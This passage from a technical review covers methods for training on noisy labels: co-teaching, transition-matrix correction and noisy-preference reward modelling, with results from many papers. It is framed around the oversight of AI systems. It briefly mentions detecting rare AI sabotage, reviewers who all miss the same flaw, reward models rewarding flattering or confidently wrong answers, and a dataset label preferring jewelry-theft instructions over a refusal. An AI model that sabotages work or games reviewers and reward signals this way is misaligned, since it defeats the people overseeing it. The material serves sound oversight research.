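| Symmetric 50% | 75.9 | 82.0 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 79.4 |
| Symmetric 20% | 94.9 | 96.3 | 97.3 | 98.9 | 99.4 |

Dropping examples at the true noise rate was never the best choice. With 45 percent noise, this keeps 70 examples per batch, about as many as are correctly labeled, so any sorting mistake lets in a mislabeled one. Dropping 1.25 times as many keeps 56, so the networks can also leave out the most doubtful examples, and the error rate falls from 12.4 to 2.1 percent.

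At 1.5 times the true rate, accuracy falls sharply under heavy noise. Han and colleagues suggest that the networks may no longer get enough data. More specifically, the filter may have removed nearly all the examples of some digits, so that the networks stopped recognizing them. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so losing three digits would limit accuracy to about 70 percent, and losing two would limit it to about 80. The actual scores were 69.5 and 79.4 percent, and they hardly varied between runs. This explanation is a guess, because Han and colleagues don't report accuracy by digit.

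A user therefore needs a good value of τ and has no clean labels to check it with. Han and colleagues suggest estimating the noise rate from a validation set. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an astronomy paper, set the rate from the known amount of noise it had added. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification* (2026) found that the fixed schedule worked poorly when the rate was unknown. It instead sets the share of each batch to discard according to how often the two networks disagree, up to half.

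Two reviewers also wanted more theory, and one wanted tests at a wider range of noise rates, from 0 to 80 percent. Another asked for tests with a larger network and on ImageNet, a much larger dataset.

### When the networks become too similar

The exchange is useful only while the networks make different mistakes. *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2019) showed that the two networks' predictions gradually converge during training. By the end, each network is in effect choosing its own examples, as MentorNet does.

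Their successor method, Co-teaching+, adds a first step that drops every example in the batch on which the two networks' predictions agree. Each network then picks its small-loss examples from the rest and passes them to the other. Training only on disagreements keeps the networks different from each other, although Decoupling's results show that disagreement alone does not filter out wrong labels. On most datasets, Co-teaching+ begins with ordinary small-loss training. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, this lasts for the first 100 of 200 epochs.

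Co-teaching+ reached 41.2 percent accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet with 50 percent symmetric noise, compared with 37.1 for co-teaching. With 20 percent symmetric noise, the figures were 47.7 and 45.6. But with 45 percent pair-flip noise, co-teaching was slightly better, at 27.4 percent compared with 26.5, and standard training was close behind at 26.1.

Later tests were less favorable. On the bowel tissue images, with half the labels wrong in ways that depended on the image, Ma and colleagues measured 86.5 percent for co-teaching in the last epochs and 66.1 for Co-teaching+. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Noisy Labels* uses disagreement mainly early in training, when the networks are unreliable, and later favors examples that several networks all pick. It reached 79.2 percent on CIFAR-10 with 45 percent pair-flip noise, compared with 72.8 for co-teaching in the same experiments, but this substantial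 gain required training 13 networks instead of two.

### Hard examples and rare classes

A correctly labeled image can also have a large loss, for example if it shows a wolf half hidden behind a tree at dusk or an animal that the network has rarely seen. The filter cannot distinguish these images from mislabeled ones.

Ma and colleagues found that co-teaching can remove whole classes from the training data. One of their datasets contains photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, one of which is much more common than the others. With 20 percent of the labels wrong, co-teaching reached 73.1 percent accuracy in the last epochs, compared with 80.0 percent for standard training. Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labeled images of the most common class. For two of the rarer classes, it discarded every correctly labeled image early in training, and its final accuracy on those classes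 was zero.

The astronomy paper, which is about separating real transient events in the sky from false detections, similarly warns that co-teaching's selection rule may discard informative examples of real events. Anyone training a detector for rare AI misbehavior would have the same problem, since the few correctly labeled cases of sabotage could look like labeling mistakes.

### Errors that are easy to learn

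The opposite failure occurs when a wrong label has a small loss. Suppose the forest photographs include 100 huskies, and volunteers label 90 of them "wolf" and 10 "dog". Both networks learn to label huskies as wolves. The 90 wrong labels then have small losses and the 10 correct ones have large losses. The filter throws out the correct labels, so the share of wrong labels among the huskies rises from 90 to 100 percent. Exchanging picks doesn't help, because both networks have learned the same thing.

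Small-loss selection therefore removes labels that don't fit the dominant pattern, whether or not the pattern is right. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) noted that methods which rely on networks fitting clean labels first often work better on random errors than on realistic ones.

Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) tested this directly in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. They degraded CIFAR-10 images, for example by blurring them or reducing the contrast, and had four image classifiers label them. For each image, they kept one classifier's label, chosen at random. They then trained new networks on these labels, paired with either the original or the degraded images. For comparison, they used an existing benchmark in which imperfect classifiers had labeled undegraded images. The table shows the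 accuracy, in percent, of networks trained on the original images.

| Source of the wrong labels | Share wrong | Standard training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers | 47.8 | 63.3 | 65.8 |
| Snow effect, moderate | 19.4 | 78.9 | 84.3 |
| Random pixel noise, moderate | 49.2 | 60.6 | 44.9 |
| Low contrast, severe | 47.3 | 59.1 | 42.8 |

Co-teaching still helped when about a fifth of the labels were wrong. When nearly half were wrong, the result depended on where the errors came from. Random pixel noise caused the classifiers to label images of many different things as frogs, which raised the share of images labeled "frog" by 22 percentage points. Only 24 percent of the images with that label showed frogs. Such errors are concentrated enough for a network to learn them as a pattern.

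Islam and colleagues explain that a wrong label can plausibly describe a degraded image, so the network fits it easily. That can't be the whole explanation, because co-teaching with pixel noise did about as badly when it trained on the original images (44.9 percent) as on the degraded ones (44.7). It may matter more that the errors are concentrated in a few classes. DivideMix, a later method, also failed on the same data. It too separates examples by their loss, but it keeps using the rejected ones without their labels.

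### Labels from real clinics

Researchers still use co-teaching as a baseline and as a component of new methods. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) adapts it to filter out mistakes in labels produced by vision-language models, and some researchers working on reward models train paired networks in a similar way. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes a successor, Jo-SRC, that replaces the fixed share of examples kept with a loss-based threshold, so the number kept can vary from batch to batch.

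Ma and colleagues compared ten methods, and co-teaching was one of the two with the highest average accuracy across all types of noise. Its good results were mostly on data with artificial errors. On three medical datasets with naturally occurring errors, it did worse than standard training. The table gives accuracy in percent over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Standard training | Co-teaching |
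|---|---|---|
| DRTiD, eye photographs | 46.4 | 38.3 |
| Kaggle DR+, eye photographs | 65.6 | 62.4 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 37.1 | 35.3 |

DRTiD, a small dataset with 1,600 training images, is the closest of these to the oversight problem, because community health workers supplied the training labels and a consensus of experts supplied the correct ones. When noisy validation labels were used to decide when to stop training, the gap grew to 59.4 percent against 36.9. Co-teaching roughly matched standard training on the first three of the five grades of eye disease but failed completely on the last two, which appear to be the most severe.

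## Estimating how the labels were corrupted

Transition-matrix methods estimate how often labelers mistake each class for each of the others. If the estimates are right, training can account for the mistakes without anyone having to identify which labels are wrong. These methods keep every label, whereas co-teaching discards those that look wrong.

### Predicting the recorded label

Suppose the forest volunteers only have to tell wolves from dogs. They record 80 percent of wolves correctly, but they also record 40 percent of dogs as wolves. The transition matrix is:

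| True class | Recorded as wolf | Recorded as dog |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Dog | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If a share p of a group of similar, blurry photographs really show wolves, the volunteers will label a share 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) of the group "wolf". If that share is 0.6, then p is 0.5, so wolves and dogs are equally common in the group, although the labels make wolves look more common.

A classifier that treats the labels as correct predicts "wolf" whenever the volunteers would say "wolf" more than half the time. This happens when p exceeds 0.25, so the classifier calls an animal a wolf even when there is a 70 percent chance that it is a dog. More labels from the same volunteers would not change this threshold.

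As with complementary labels, forward correction passes the network's probability p(k) for each true class k through the matrix T, then compares the result with the label ȳ that the volunteer actually gave:

loss = −log( Σₖ p(k) T(k, ȳ) )

Once the network predicts the recorded labels correctly, its probabilities before the matrix is applied are those of the true classes, and users take these as its predictions. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) proved in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this method produces the same classifier as training on clean labels. AI agents have since applied the same idea to the labels of a weak teacher model.

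They also tested a "backward" correction, which multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix. In the example, a photograph labeled "wolf" gets 1.5 times the loss for "wolf" minus 0.5 times the loss for "dog". This is risk rewriting again, with the same weakness that the subtracted part can make the total negative. Forward correction usually did better.

The table shows how much accuracy, given in percent, depends on knowing the matrix. Patrini and colleagues changed labels to those of a similar class, such as "truck" to "automobile". They changed 60 percent of the labels in the affected classes, or 40 percent for the film reviews.

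| Dataset | Ordinary training, no added errors | Ordinary training | Forward, true matrix | Forward, estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.9 | 53.0 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| Film reviews | 86.7 | 58.1 | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 53.6 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5 | 17.1 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

On CIFAR-100, where the changes affected every class, correcting with the true matrix undid almost all the damage even though most of the labels were wrong. Correcting with the estimated matrix was slightly worse than no correction.

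Forward correction helped less with real errors. Clothing1M has a million photographs of clothes with unreliable labels, plus 50,000 with clean ones. Patrini and colleagues measured the matrix from photographs that had both kinds of label, but forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.8 percent. Training on the 50,000 clean labels alone gave 75.2 percent, and using them to fine-tune the corrected network gave 80.4 percent. One likely reason for the small gain from the matrix is that the errors depend on the photograph as well as the class. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a statistical test that found this dependence in Clothing1M.

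### Two explanations for the same labels

Without clean labels, researchers have to estimate the matrix from the noisy labels themselves, and these fit more than one explanation.

Suppose the volunteers label every kind of photograph "wolf" between 40 and 80 percent of the time. Perhaps some photographs are unmistakable, but the volunteers mislabel 20 percent of wolves and 40 percent of dogs. Or perhaps the volunteers never make mistakes, but the photographs are so poor that even the most wolflike ones show dogs 20 percent of the time. The recorded labels would be the same in both cases. But if a photograph gets the label "wolf" 55 percent of the time, the first explanation implies a 37.5 percent chance that it shows a wolf, and the second implies a 55 percent chance.

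Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe this in general terms in *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points*. Any transition matrix can be split into a product of two matrices, and one of them can be treated as uncertainty in the photographs instead of error by the volunteers. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) also needs structural assumptions to resolve this ambiguity.

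Methods usually assume that the data include anchor points, which are examples that certainly belong to one class, such as a photograph that could only show a wolf. The volunteers label such photographs "wolf" 80 percent of the time and "dog" 20 percent of the time, and these percentages are the wolf row of the matrix. Nobody has to know in advance which photographs are anchor points. Patrini and colleagues train a network on the noisy labels, find the photograph to which it assigns the highest probability of the label "wolf", and use its predicted probabilities for that photograph as the wolf row.

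This method probably failed on CIFAR-100 because of how the labels changed. If 60 percent of beaver images are relabeled "dolphin" and only 40 percent of dolphin images keep that label, the images most likely to have the label "dolphin" show beavers, and the method mistakes them for perfect examples of dolphins.

It also goes wrong if a class has no anchor points. Suppose that even the most doglike photographs have a 20 percent chance of showing a wolf. The volunteers label 48 percent of them "wolf", and the researchers take that as the error rate for dogs, instead of the true 40 percent. The corrected classifier then predicts "wolf" only when the true probability is above 0.6. Estimating π in PU learning likewise requires positives that no negative resembles.

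### Relaxing the need for anchor points

*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019), by Xiaobo Xia and colleagues including Niu and Sugiyama, showed that the correction can be sensitive to small errors in the matrix. In its five-class example, changing two entries, by 2 percent of the matrix's total, moved the most probable class from the fourth to the third. Patrini and colleagues had found that small errors in the matrix did only mild harm. These findings can both be true because a small error changes the prediction only for examples near a boundary between classes.

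T-Revision, a method by Xia and colleagues, starts with the matrix estimated from the most anchor-like examples and adds an adjustment to each entry, which it learns together with the classifier. During training, each label gets a weight equal to the estimated probability that it is the true class, divided by the estimated probability that volunteers would record it. Labels that volunteers give too readily therefore count for less. If a photograph is equally likely to show a wolf or a dog, but volunteers would label it "wolf" 60% of the time, the label "wolf" gets a weight of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and "dog" gets 0.5/0.4, or 1.25.

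T-Revision improved accuracy in experiments by Xia and colleagues, but they did not prove that the adjusted matrix is correct. They checked the adjustments on held-out noisy labels, so they could not tell which of two explanations was right if both fit those labels equally well.

Li and colleagues, again including Niu and Sugiyama, used geometry to supply a proof. With three animals, each row of the matrix is a point, and the three points form a triangle. The label probabilities for any photograph are a weighted average of the rows, so they lie inside the triangle. Many triangles could enclose the points for all the photographs, and their method, VolMinNet, searches for the smallest. It trains the classifier and the matrix together, with a penalty on the size of the triangle. It also requires that, for every class, the correct label be the most common one.

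If there are anchor points, they sit at the corners and determine the triangle. Li and colleagues proved that the smallest triangle containing all the photographs is still the right one under a weaker condition, which they call "sufficiently scattered". Roughly, the photographs must spread far enough along the sides that no smaller or rotated triangle could contain them all. Photographs that are certainly not of a fox but could be of a wolf or a dog lie on a side, so they can replace perfect examples.

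With two classes, however, the weaker condition still requires anchor points. The triangle becomes a line segment, and the photographs determine its ends only if some of them lie exactly there. Many oversight questions, such as whether an answer is safe, have only two classes.

People can also rule out label confusions that never happen, which leaves fewer matrix entries to estimate. Sugiyama listed this in 2023 as using human cognition as a "mask" for the matrix.

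None of this work showed how far off an estimate might be with a given amount of data. de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, give what they believe is the first such guarantee. Instead of relying on a single most wolflike photograph, they train a classifier to pick out a small group in which the label "wolf" is as common as possible, then count the labels in that group. The error in each entry of the wolf row is at most

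C × (share of the group that are not wolves) + √(2 log(K/δ) / m)

with probability 1 − δ, where K is the number of classes and m the size of the group. C is 2 divided by the gap between how often volunteers record wolves as "wolf" and how often they do so for the class they most often confuse with wolves. In the example it is 2/0.4, or 5.

The guarantee is loose. For 1,000 photographs, of which 1 percent show dogs, the bound at 95 percent confidence is about 14 percentage points, although the actual error would usually be 1 or 2. The bound also includes the share of the group that are not wolves, which nobody can measure from noisy labels. De Juan and colleagues treat this as an unavoidable bias when there are no anchor points.

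In their experiments on images of letters and digits, the new method's error kept falling as the data grew, while the older anchor-point method's error leveled off. They warn that the new method may struggle when some classes are rare, as sabotage would be among an AI system's outputs.

### When the right matrix doesn't help

In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) used forward correction with the true matrix and trained for a long time. On both CIFAR datasets, accuracy rose, then fell to the level of training without correction.

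In the wolf example, the forward loss for a photograph labeled "wolf" is −log(0.4 + 0.4p), which is lowest when the network sets p to 1. For a photograph labeled "dog", it is −log(0.6 − 0.4p), which is lowest when p is 0. A network that can memorize each photograph separately therefore gets the lowest loss by predicting that every label is correct. The correction works only while the network has to give similar photographs similar predictions, so that it fits those predictions to the mixture of labels the photographs received.

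Feng and colleagues tried to keep the network in that state by freezing the features it had learned in pretraining, training only a simple classifier on top, and blending pairs of images. When 80 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels were random errors, this raised the accuracy of forward correction from 63.3 to 85.6 percent. But frozen features limit what the classifier can learn. On Clothing1M, the same approach reached only 61.9 percent, compared with 69.0 percent for ordinary training. Letting the pretrained features change during training raised its accuracy to 72.2 percent.

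Collecting more labels for each image also helped. As the number rose from one to ten, forward correction with the true matrix approached the accuracy of a network trained only on the correctly labeled examples. Its confidence was much closer to its accuracy. This suggests asking several overseers to judge the same answer, provided their mistakes are independent.

### Errors that depend on the example

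All the methods so far use the same matrix for every photograph. If each photograph has its own matrix, a method needs some restriction to reduce the number of unknowns.

*Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020), also by Xia and colleagues, assumes that mistakes arise from parts of the image. A volunteer might misread a pointed ear or a gray coat wherever it appears. The method breaks the images into parts, uses anchor points to estimate a matrix for each part, and combines these to approximate each image's matrix. With three animals and five parts, it has to estimate 30 free entries in total, instead of six for every photograph. The method outperformed earlier ones, especially when many labels were wrong, but it still needs anchor points and works less well the more mistakes come from the whole scene.

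*MIND* (2026) applies a similar restriction to errors made by models. It assumes that the errors on each input are a mixture of a few hidden types, each with its own matrix. Under its assumptions, and if the matrices are invertible, the noisy labels determine the matrices and the mixture for each input, though not the order of the types. The proof covers only labelers whose mistakes fall into a few types.

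For two classes, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) allows the error rates to vary freely from one example to the next, as long as the two rates add up to less than 1 for every example, not just on average. In the wolf example they add up to 0.6. If they added up to 1 for some kind of photograph, volunteers would be equally likely to say "wolf" whichever animal it showed, so their labels would carry no information about the animal.

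How much this matters depends on the mistakes people make in practice. Ma and colleagues found that matrix-estimation methods did much worse on medical images when the errors depended on the image than when they were random. Even with random errors, VolMinNet's estimates became much less accurate once more than half the labels were wrong. But those errors were artificial, and most datasets with natural errors have no clean labels to check against.

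*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) addressed this by having people relabel the CIFAR images, whose true classes are known. In the resulting CIFAR-10N dataset, three workers labeled each training image. A label picked at random from the three is wrong about 18 percent of the time. A "worst" version uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, and 40.2 percent of its labels are wrong. CIFAR-100N, the version for the hundred-class dataset, has one worker's label per image.

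*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) compared the leading methods on these datasets with a classifier that ignores the errors. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Majority vote | One worker | Worst label | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 97.7 | 97.4 | 96.3 | 73.8 |
| ILL | 96.4 | 96.1 | 93.6 | 68.1 |
| PLS | 96.1 | 95.9 | 93.8 | 73.3 |
| DivideMix | 95.0 | 95.2 | 92.6 | 71.1 |
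| Ignoring the errors | 98.7 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 83.2 |

Ignoring the errors won everywhere except on the worst labels. Sugiyama is a co-author of ILL, which it beat by 15 points on CIFAR-100N.

The winning classifier was a simple linear one, trained on features from DINOv2, a large image model that had already learned from other images without labels. Zhu and colleagues say that overall accuracy depends entirely on the quality of the features. The table therefore shows that good features and a simple classifier can make special treatment of label errors unnecessary, but not that ignoring errors is better when every method has the same features.

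### When ignoring the errors is good enough

The theory in Zhu and colleagues' paper, subtitled *Ignorance Is Bliss*, concerns how much of the true signal survives in the noisy labels. For two classes, they measure this for each kind of photograph by dividing the noisy labels' margin over one half by the true margin. Suppose a photograph has a 90 percent chance of showing a wolf, and the volunteers would label it "wolf" 76 percent of the time. The true margin is 0.4 and the volunteers' margin is 0.26, so the relative signal strength is 0.26/0.4, or 0.65. It is zero if the volunteers' most common label is wrong.

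Let ε be the share of photographs whose signal strength is no higher than a chosen level κ, and let K be the number of classes. Zhu and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method that sees only noisy labels will have an error rate at least ε(K − 1)/K higher than that of the best possible classifier. For a classifier that ignores the noise, the error rate will be at most ε higher. Both bounds also have a term that shrinks as the data grow, but more slowly when κ is small. The upper bound assumes a classifier flexible enough to learn the most common label but too simple to memorize individual ones, so they used a linear classifier.

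With two classes and an ε of 10 percent, no method can guarantee fewer than 5 extra errors per 100 photographs. Ignoring the noise guarantees at most about 10, which Zhu and colleagues call nearly optimal.

The lower bound applies to methods that make no further assumptions. Forward correction also assumes that the errors depend only on the class, which helps if it is true. In the wolf example, the signal strength is zero for every photograph with a 25 to 50 percent chance of showing a wolf. A classifier that ignores the noise gets all of these photographs wrong, but forward correction gets them right if it uses the correct matrix.

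Ignoring the noise costs nothing in the long run if the most common label is correct for every kind of photograph. Zhu and colleagues give two exact conditions for this:

- If every photograph shows clearly which class it belongs to, the correct label only has to be more common than any single wrong one. With ten classes, almost 90 percent of the labels could be wrong.
- If some photographs are ambiguous, and nothing more is known about them, every class must have the same error rate, the errors must spread evenly over the wrong classes, and the correct label must still be the most common one.

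The volunteers mislabel dogs twice as often as wolves, so their errors meet the first condition but not the second. These errors do no lasting harm in a forest where every animal is easy to identify.

The approach fails for the huskies that most volunteers label "wolf". Their signal strength is zero, and the theory offers no way to recover the right answer from the labels alone. Zhu and colleagues estimated that such cases make up at most about 4 percent of CIFAR-10N, even with the worst labels. That is encouraging, but the trucks and cats in CIFAR-10 are easy to recognize. The share could be far higher for an AI system's work if most reviewers miss the same flaw. Measuring that share requires clean labels.

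### How pretrained language models respond

Language models also begin with features from pretraining, and they resist some kinds of error much better than others. Dawei Zhu tested this on BERT, an early pretrained language model, in a 2025 doctoral thesis at Saarland University, *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*. When 70 percent of the labels on a set of English news articles were random errors, accuracy fell by only about 10 percent. Like the image networks, BERT memorized the wrong labels only later in training, and a validation set with the same kind of errors was enough to show when to stop training.

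The other test used news in Yorùbá and Hausa, with labels from word lists. For example, a text that mentioned an African country or capital might get the label "Africa". A third of the Yorùbá labels and half of the Hausa labels were wrong. Accuracy on the Hausa texts was up to 35 percent lower than with clean labels, although a smaller share of the labels was wrong than in the English test. But the English test had 108,000 training examples and the Hausa test only 2,045, so the type of error may not explain the whole difference.

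Methods designed for noisy labels hardly helped, even though Zhu gave one of them the true transition matrix and gave co-teaching the true error rate. On the Yorùbá and Hausa texts, the best method beat ordinary training with early stopping by less than 1.5 percentage points. The matrix records how often each topic gets each wrong label, but not that the mistakes occur in texts containing particular words.

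For Yorùbá and Hausa, the losses also gave small-loss selection little information about which labels were wrong. Zhu compared the losses of correct and wrong labels at the point where training stopped. A wrong label had a larger loss than a correct one 96 percent of the time for the English articles, 77 percent for Yorùbá and 65 percent for Hausa. Guessing would give 50 percent.

In later experiments, pretrained models often learned the wrong labels from such rules faster than the correct ones. Early stopping still worked, but only with a small validation set of clean labels. When Zhu fine-tuned larger language models to translate, 32 high-quality examples gave better results than 1,024 medium-quality ones.

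## Reward models trained on noisy human preferences

Annotators choose which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and a reward model learns from these choices to score individual answers. Developers then train a language model to write answers with high scores, so mistakes in the reward model carry over to the language model.

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that an annotator picks A is:

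P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the answer the annotator picked. Suppose a correct answer scores 2 and a wrong one scores 1. The predicted probability that the annotator picks the correct answer is 0.73, so the loss is 0.31 if they do and 1.31 if they don't. When the annotator picks the wrong answer, training raises its score and lowers the score of the correct one.

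*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), by Nishimori, Zhang, Sugiyama and colleagues at RIKEN AIP and the University of Tokyo, points out that training a reward model on human preferences is two-class classification. The input is a pair of answers and the class is which one is better, so a careless mistake flips the label. The same holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

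### How often annotators disagree

In *TaP* (2025), human annotators compared pairs of answers to 300 prompts and agreed with each other almost 80 percent of the time. *TaP* cites agreement rates of 60 to 75 percent for comparison. Agreement is lower on matters of taste. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), annotators judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

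If one argument in each pair is better and annotators make mistakes independently, 56 percent agreement means that each annotator is wrong about a third of the time. But shared mistakes can't be detected from the agreement rate, because annotators who all prefer the worse argument agree perfectly.

Estimates of the share of wrong labels vary widely. HH-RLHF is a large set of comparisons that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless models. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) cite reports that over 25 percent of the feedback in HH-RLHF is inconsistent. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software that flags suspicious labels. They estimated that 39 percent of labels were wrong in HH-RLHF, 48 percent in another human-labeled dataset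 and only 1.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Such software compares labels with a model's predictions, so it can make the same mistakes as small-loss selection.

Some of the errors are obvious. In one HH-RLHF comparison, the preferred answer explains how to steal a neighbor's jewelry and the rejected one is a refusal to help.

### Two reward models that check each other

That example comes from Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), who adapted co-teaching to preferences in *Two Minds Better Than One*. Their method, Collaborative Reward Modeling, trains two reward models at once. Each model trains on the small-loss pairs that the other picks from each batch. Zhang and colleagues call this process peer review.

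They add a curriculum because reward models that have already learned wrong preferences could pass their errors to each other. At the start of each epoch, the algorithm sorts all pairs by how far the preferred answer outscores the rejected one, so training moves from easy pairs to hard ones. The sorting fits somewhat awkwardly with the filter, which drops the same share of every batch even though the flipped pairs tend to gather in the last ones.

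To test the method, Zhang and colleagues flipped 20 or 40 percent of the training labels at random. They dropped 30 percent of each batch when they had flipped 40 percent of the labels, and 20 percent of each batch when they had flipped 20 percent or added no flips. For practical use, they suggest estimating the noise rate by having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5 percent of the data.

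The table shows the percentage of cases in which models trained on HH-RLHF gave the better answer a higher score on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The models had 3 billion parameters.

| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| One model filtering its own data | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| One model, curriculum only | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
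| Two models, peer review only | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
| Two models, both parts | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

With 40 percent of the labels flipped, the full method gained 9.9 points over standard training. The curriculum alone, which discards nothing, gained 7.1, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on finding wrong labels. The gain was larger without added flips, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the original data contain unreliable preferences. That larger gain may be unreliable, because the standard model's scores without added flips are identical to those reported for a model trained on a different dataset with 40 percent flips. One of the two entries is presumably a copying error.

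Accuracy fell in some categories even though the average rose. With 40 percent of the preference labels flipped, accuracy on reasoning rose from 72.5 to 86.2 percent, but accuracy on safety fell from 71.2 to 68.9 percent. On "Chat Hard", a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, it fell from 44.1 to 34.9 percent, where guessing would score 50. The improved model therefore preferred the worse answer in about two thirds of those comparisons.

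### Leaving suspect ratings out

SelectiveRM, which Pan, Yang and colleagues proposed in their paper on optimal transport, works on single answers that someone has rated good or bad. It also discards suspect labels, but it identifies them partly from similar answers.

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest total cost. Here the warehouses are answers with their recorded ratings, and the shops are the same answers with the reward model's predicted ratings. The cost of shipping from one answer to another is the distance between their meanings plus the difference between the first answer's recorded rating and the second's predicted rating.

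Suppose someone has rated a rude, useless answer "good". It matches other rude answers poorly because the model predicts "bad" for them, and it matches polite, useful answers poorly because the texts are so different. Ordinary optimal transport has to match every rated answer to something, so the wrong rating still pulls the model toward it. SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share, such as 80 percent if about 20 percent of the ratings are wrong. It leaves out the worst matches, and the model doesn't train on them. As in co-teaching, the user has to choose the share.

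Pan, Yang and colleagues measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average rating. On HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated for helpfulness, SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.09 to 0.31, while co-teaching reached 0.12. A version that left ratings out without comparing the texts reached 0.28, so most of the gain came from leaving ratings out.

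They acknowledge that the method assumes correct ratings are more consistent with the texts than wrong ones, and that it may fail when noise resembles a systematic pattern. For example, if raters mark most flattering answers "good", those ratings are consistent with one another, so the few raters who marked such answers down look mistaken.

### Adding a few clean ratings

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a second team with the same lead author, lets the error rates differ from one answer to the next. Noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to determine such rates, so the team adds a small set of clean ratings. Its members work at Zhejiang University, the company Xiaohongshu, and universities in Singapore, the United States and Abu Dhabi, and none lists a RIKEN affiliation.

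CleanRM also uses single rated answers. It argues that clicks and likes are easier to collect than comparisons, and leaves the extension to pairs for future work. For each answer x, a small network estimates two error rates: μ(x), the chance that a good answer gets a bad rating, and ν(x), the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. Together they form a transition matrix for that answer.

With r equal to 1 for a recorded "good" and 0 for "bad", the estimated true rating is:

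r̂ = (r − ν(x)) / (1 − μ(x) − ν(x))

If μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.4, a recorded "good" becomes 1.5 and a recorded "bad" becomes −1. Neither is a possible rating, but they average to the correct one. Good answers are rated "good" 80 percent of the time, so their average is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1. The average for bad answers is 0.

CleanRM then uses optimal transport to match these corrected ratings with the clean ones. If the estimated error rates are wrong, answers that resemble clean "good" answers get corrected ratings far from 1, which increases the total mismatch. Training adjusts the rates to reduce it. Finally, CleanRM trains the reward model with the "backward" correction from transition-matrix work, using each answer's own error rates. The result is unbiased if the estimated rates are right and μ + ν is below 1 for every answer.

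In the tests, 5 percent of the ratings stayed clean. The table shows R² on three datasets.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Forward correction | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Co-teaching | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef, which also uses clean ratings | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

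Estimating a separate error rate for each answer mattered most. With a single rate for the whole dataset, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.34 to 0.10. The team also used the better reward model to train Qwen3-8B, which then scored 0.79 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, compared with 0.67 after ordinary training.

The noise was more realistic than random flips but still artificial. The team trained a reward model on the original ratings and used its predictions to set how likely each rating was to flip. They treated the original ratings as correct, both for the clean 5 percent and for the final test. In UltraFeedback, a language model supplied those ratings. If that model rated confident wrong answers too highly, a reward model that did the same would score better on the test.

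### What theory guarantees

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) proved that methods such as DPO can tolerate a great deal of random noise. They assume that the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, one for each preferred response, and that each label flips independently with probability ε. Training stops after a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, then with high probability the share of new pairs the model gets wrong is at most

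c × exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where d is the number of dimensions in the representation, γ measures how tight the clusters are, and c is a constant. The flip rate does not appear in the bound. It only has to stay below one half by a margin that shrinks as the data grow. The number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithms, so going from 10 to 40 percent flips requires about 16 times as much data.

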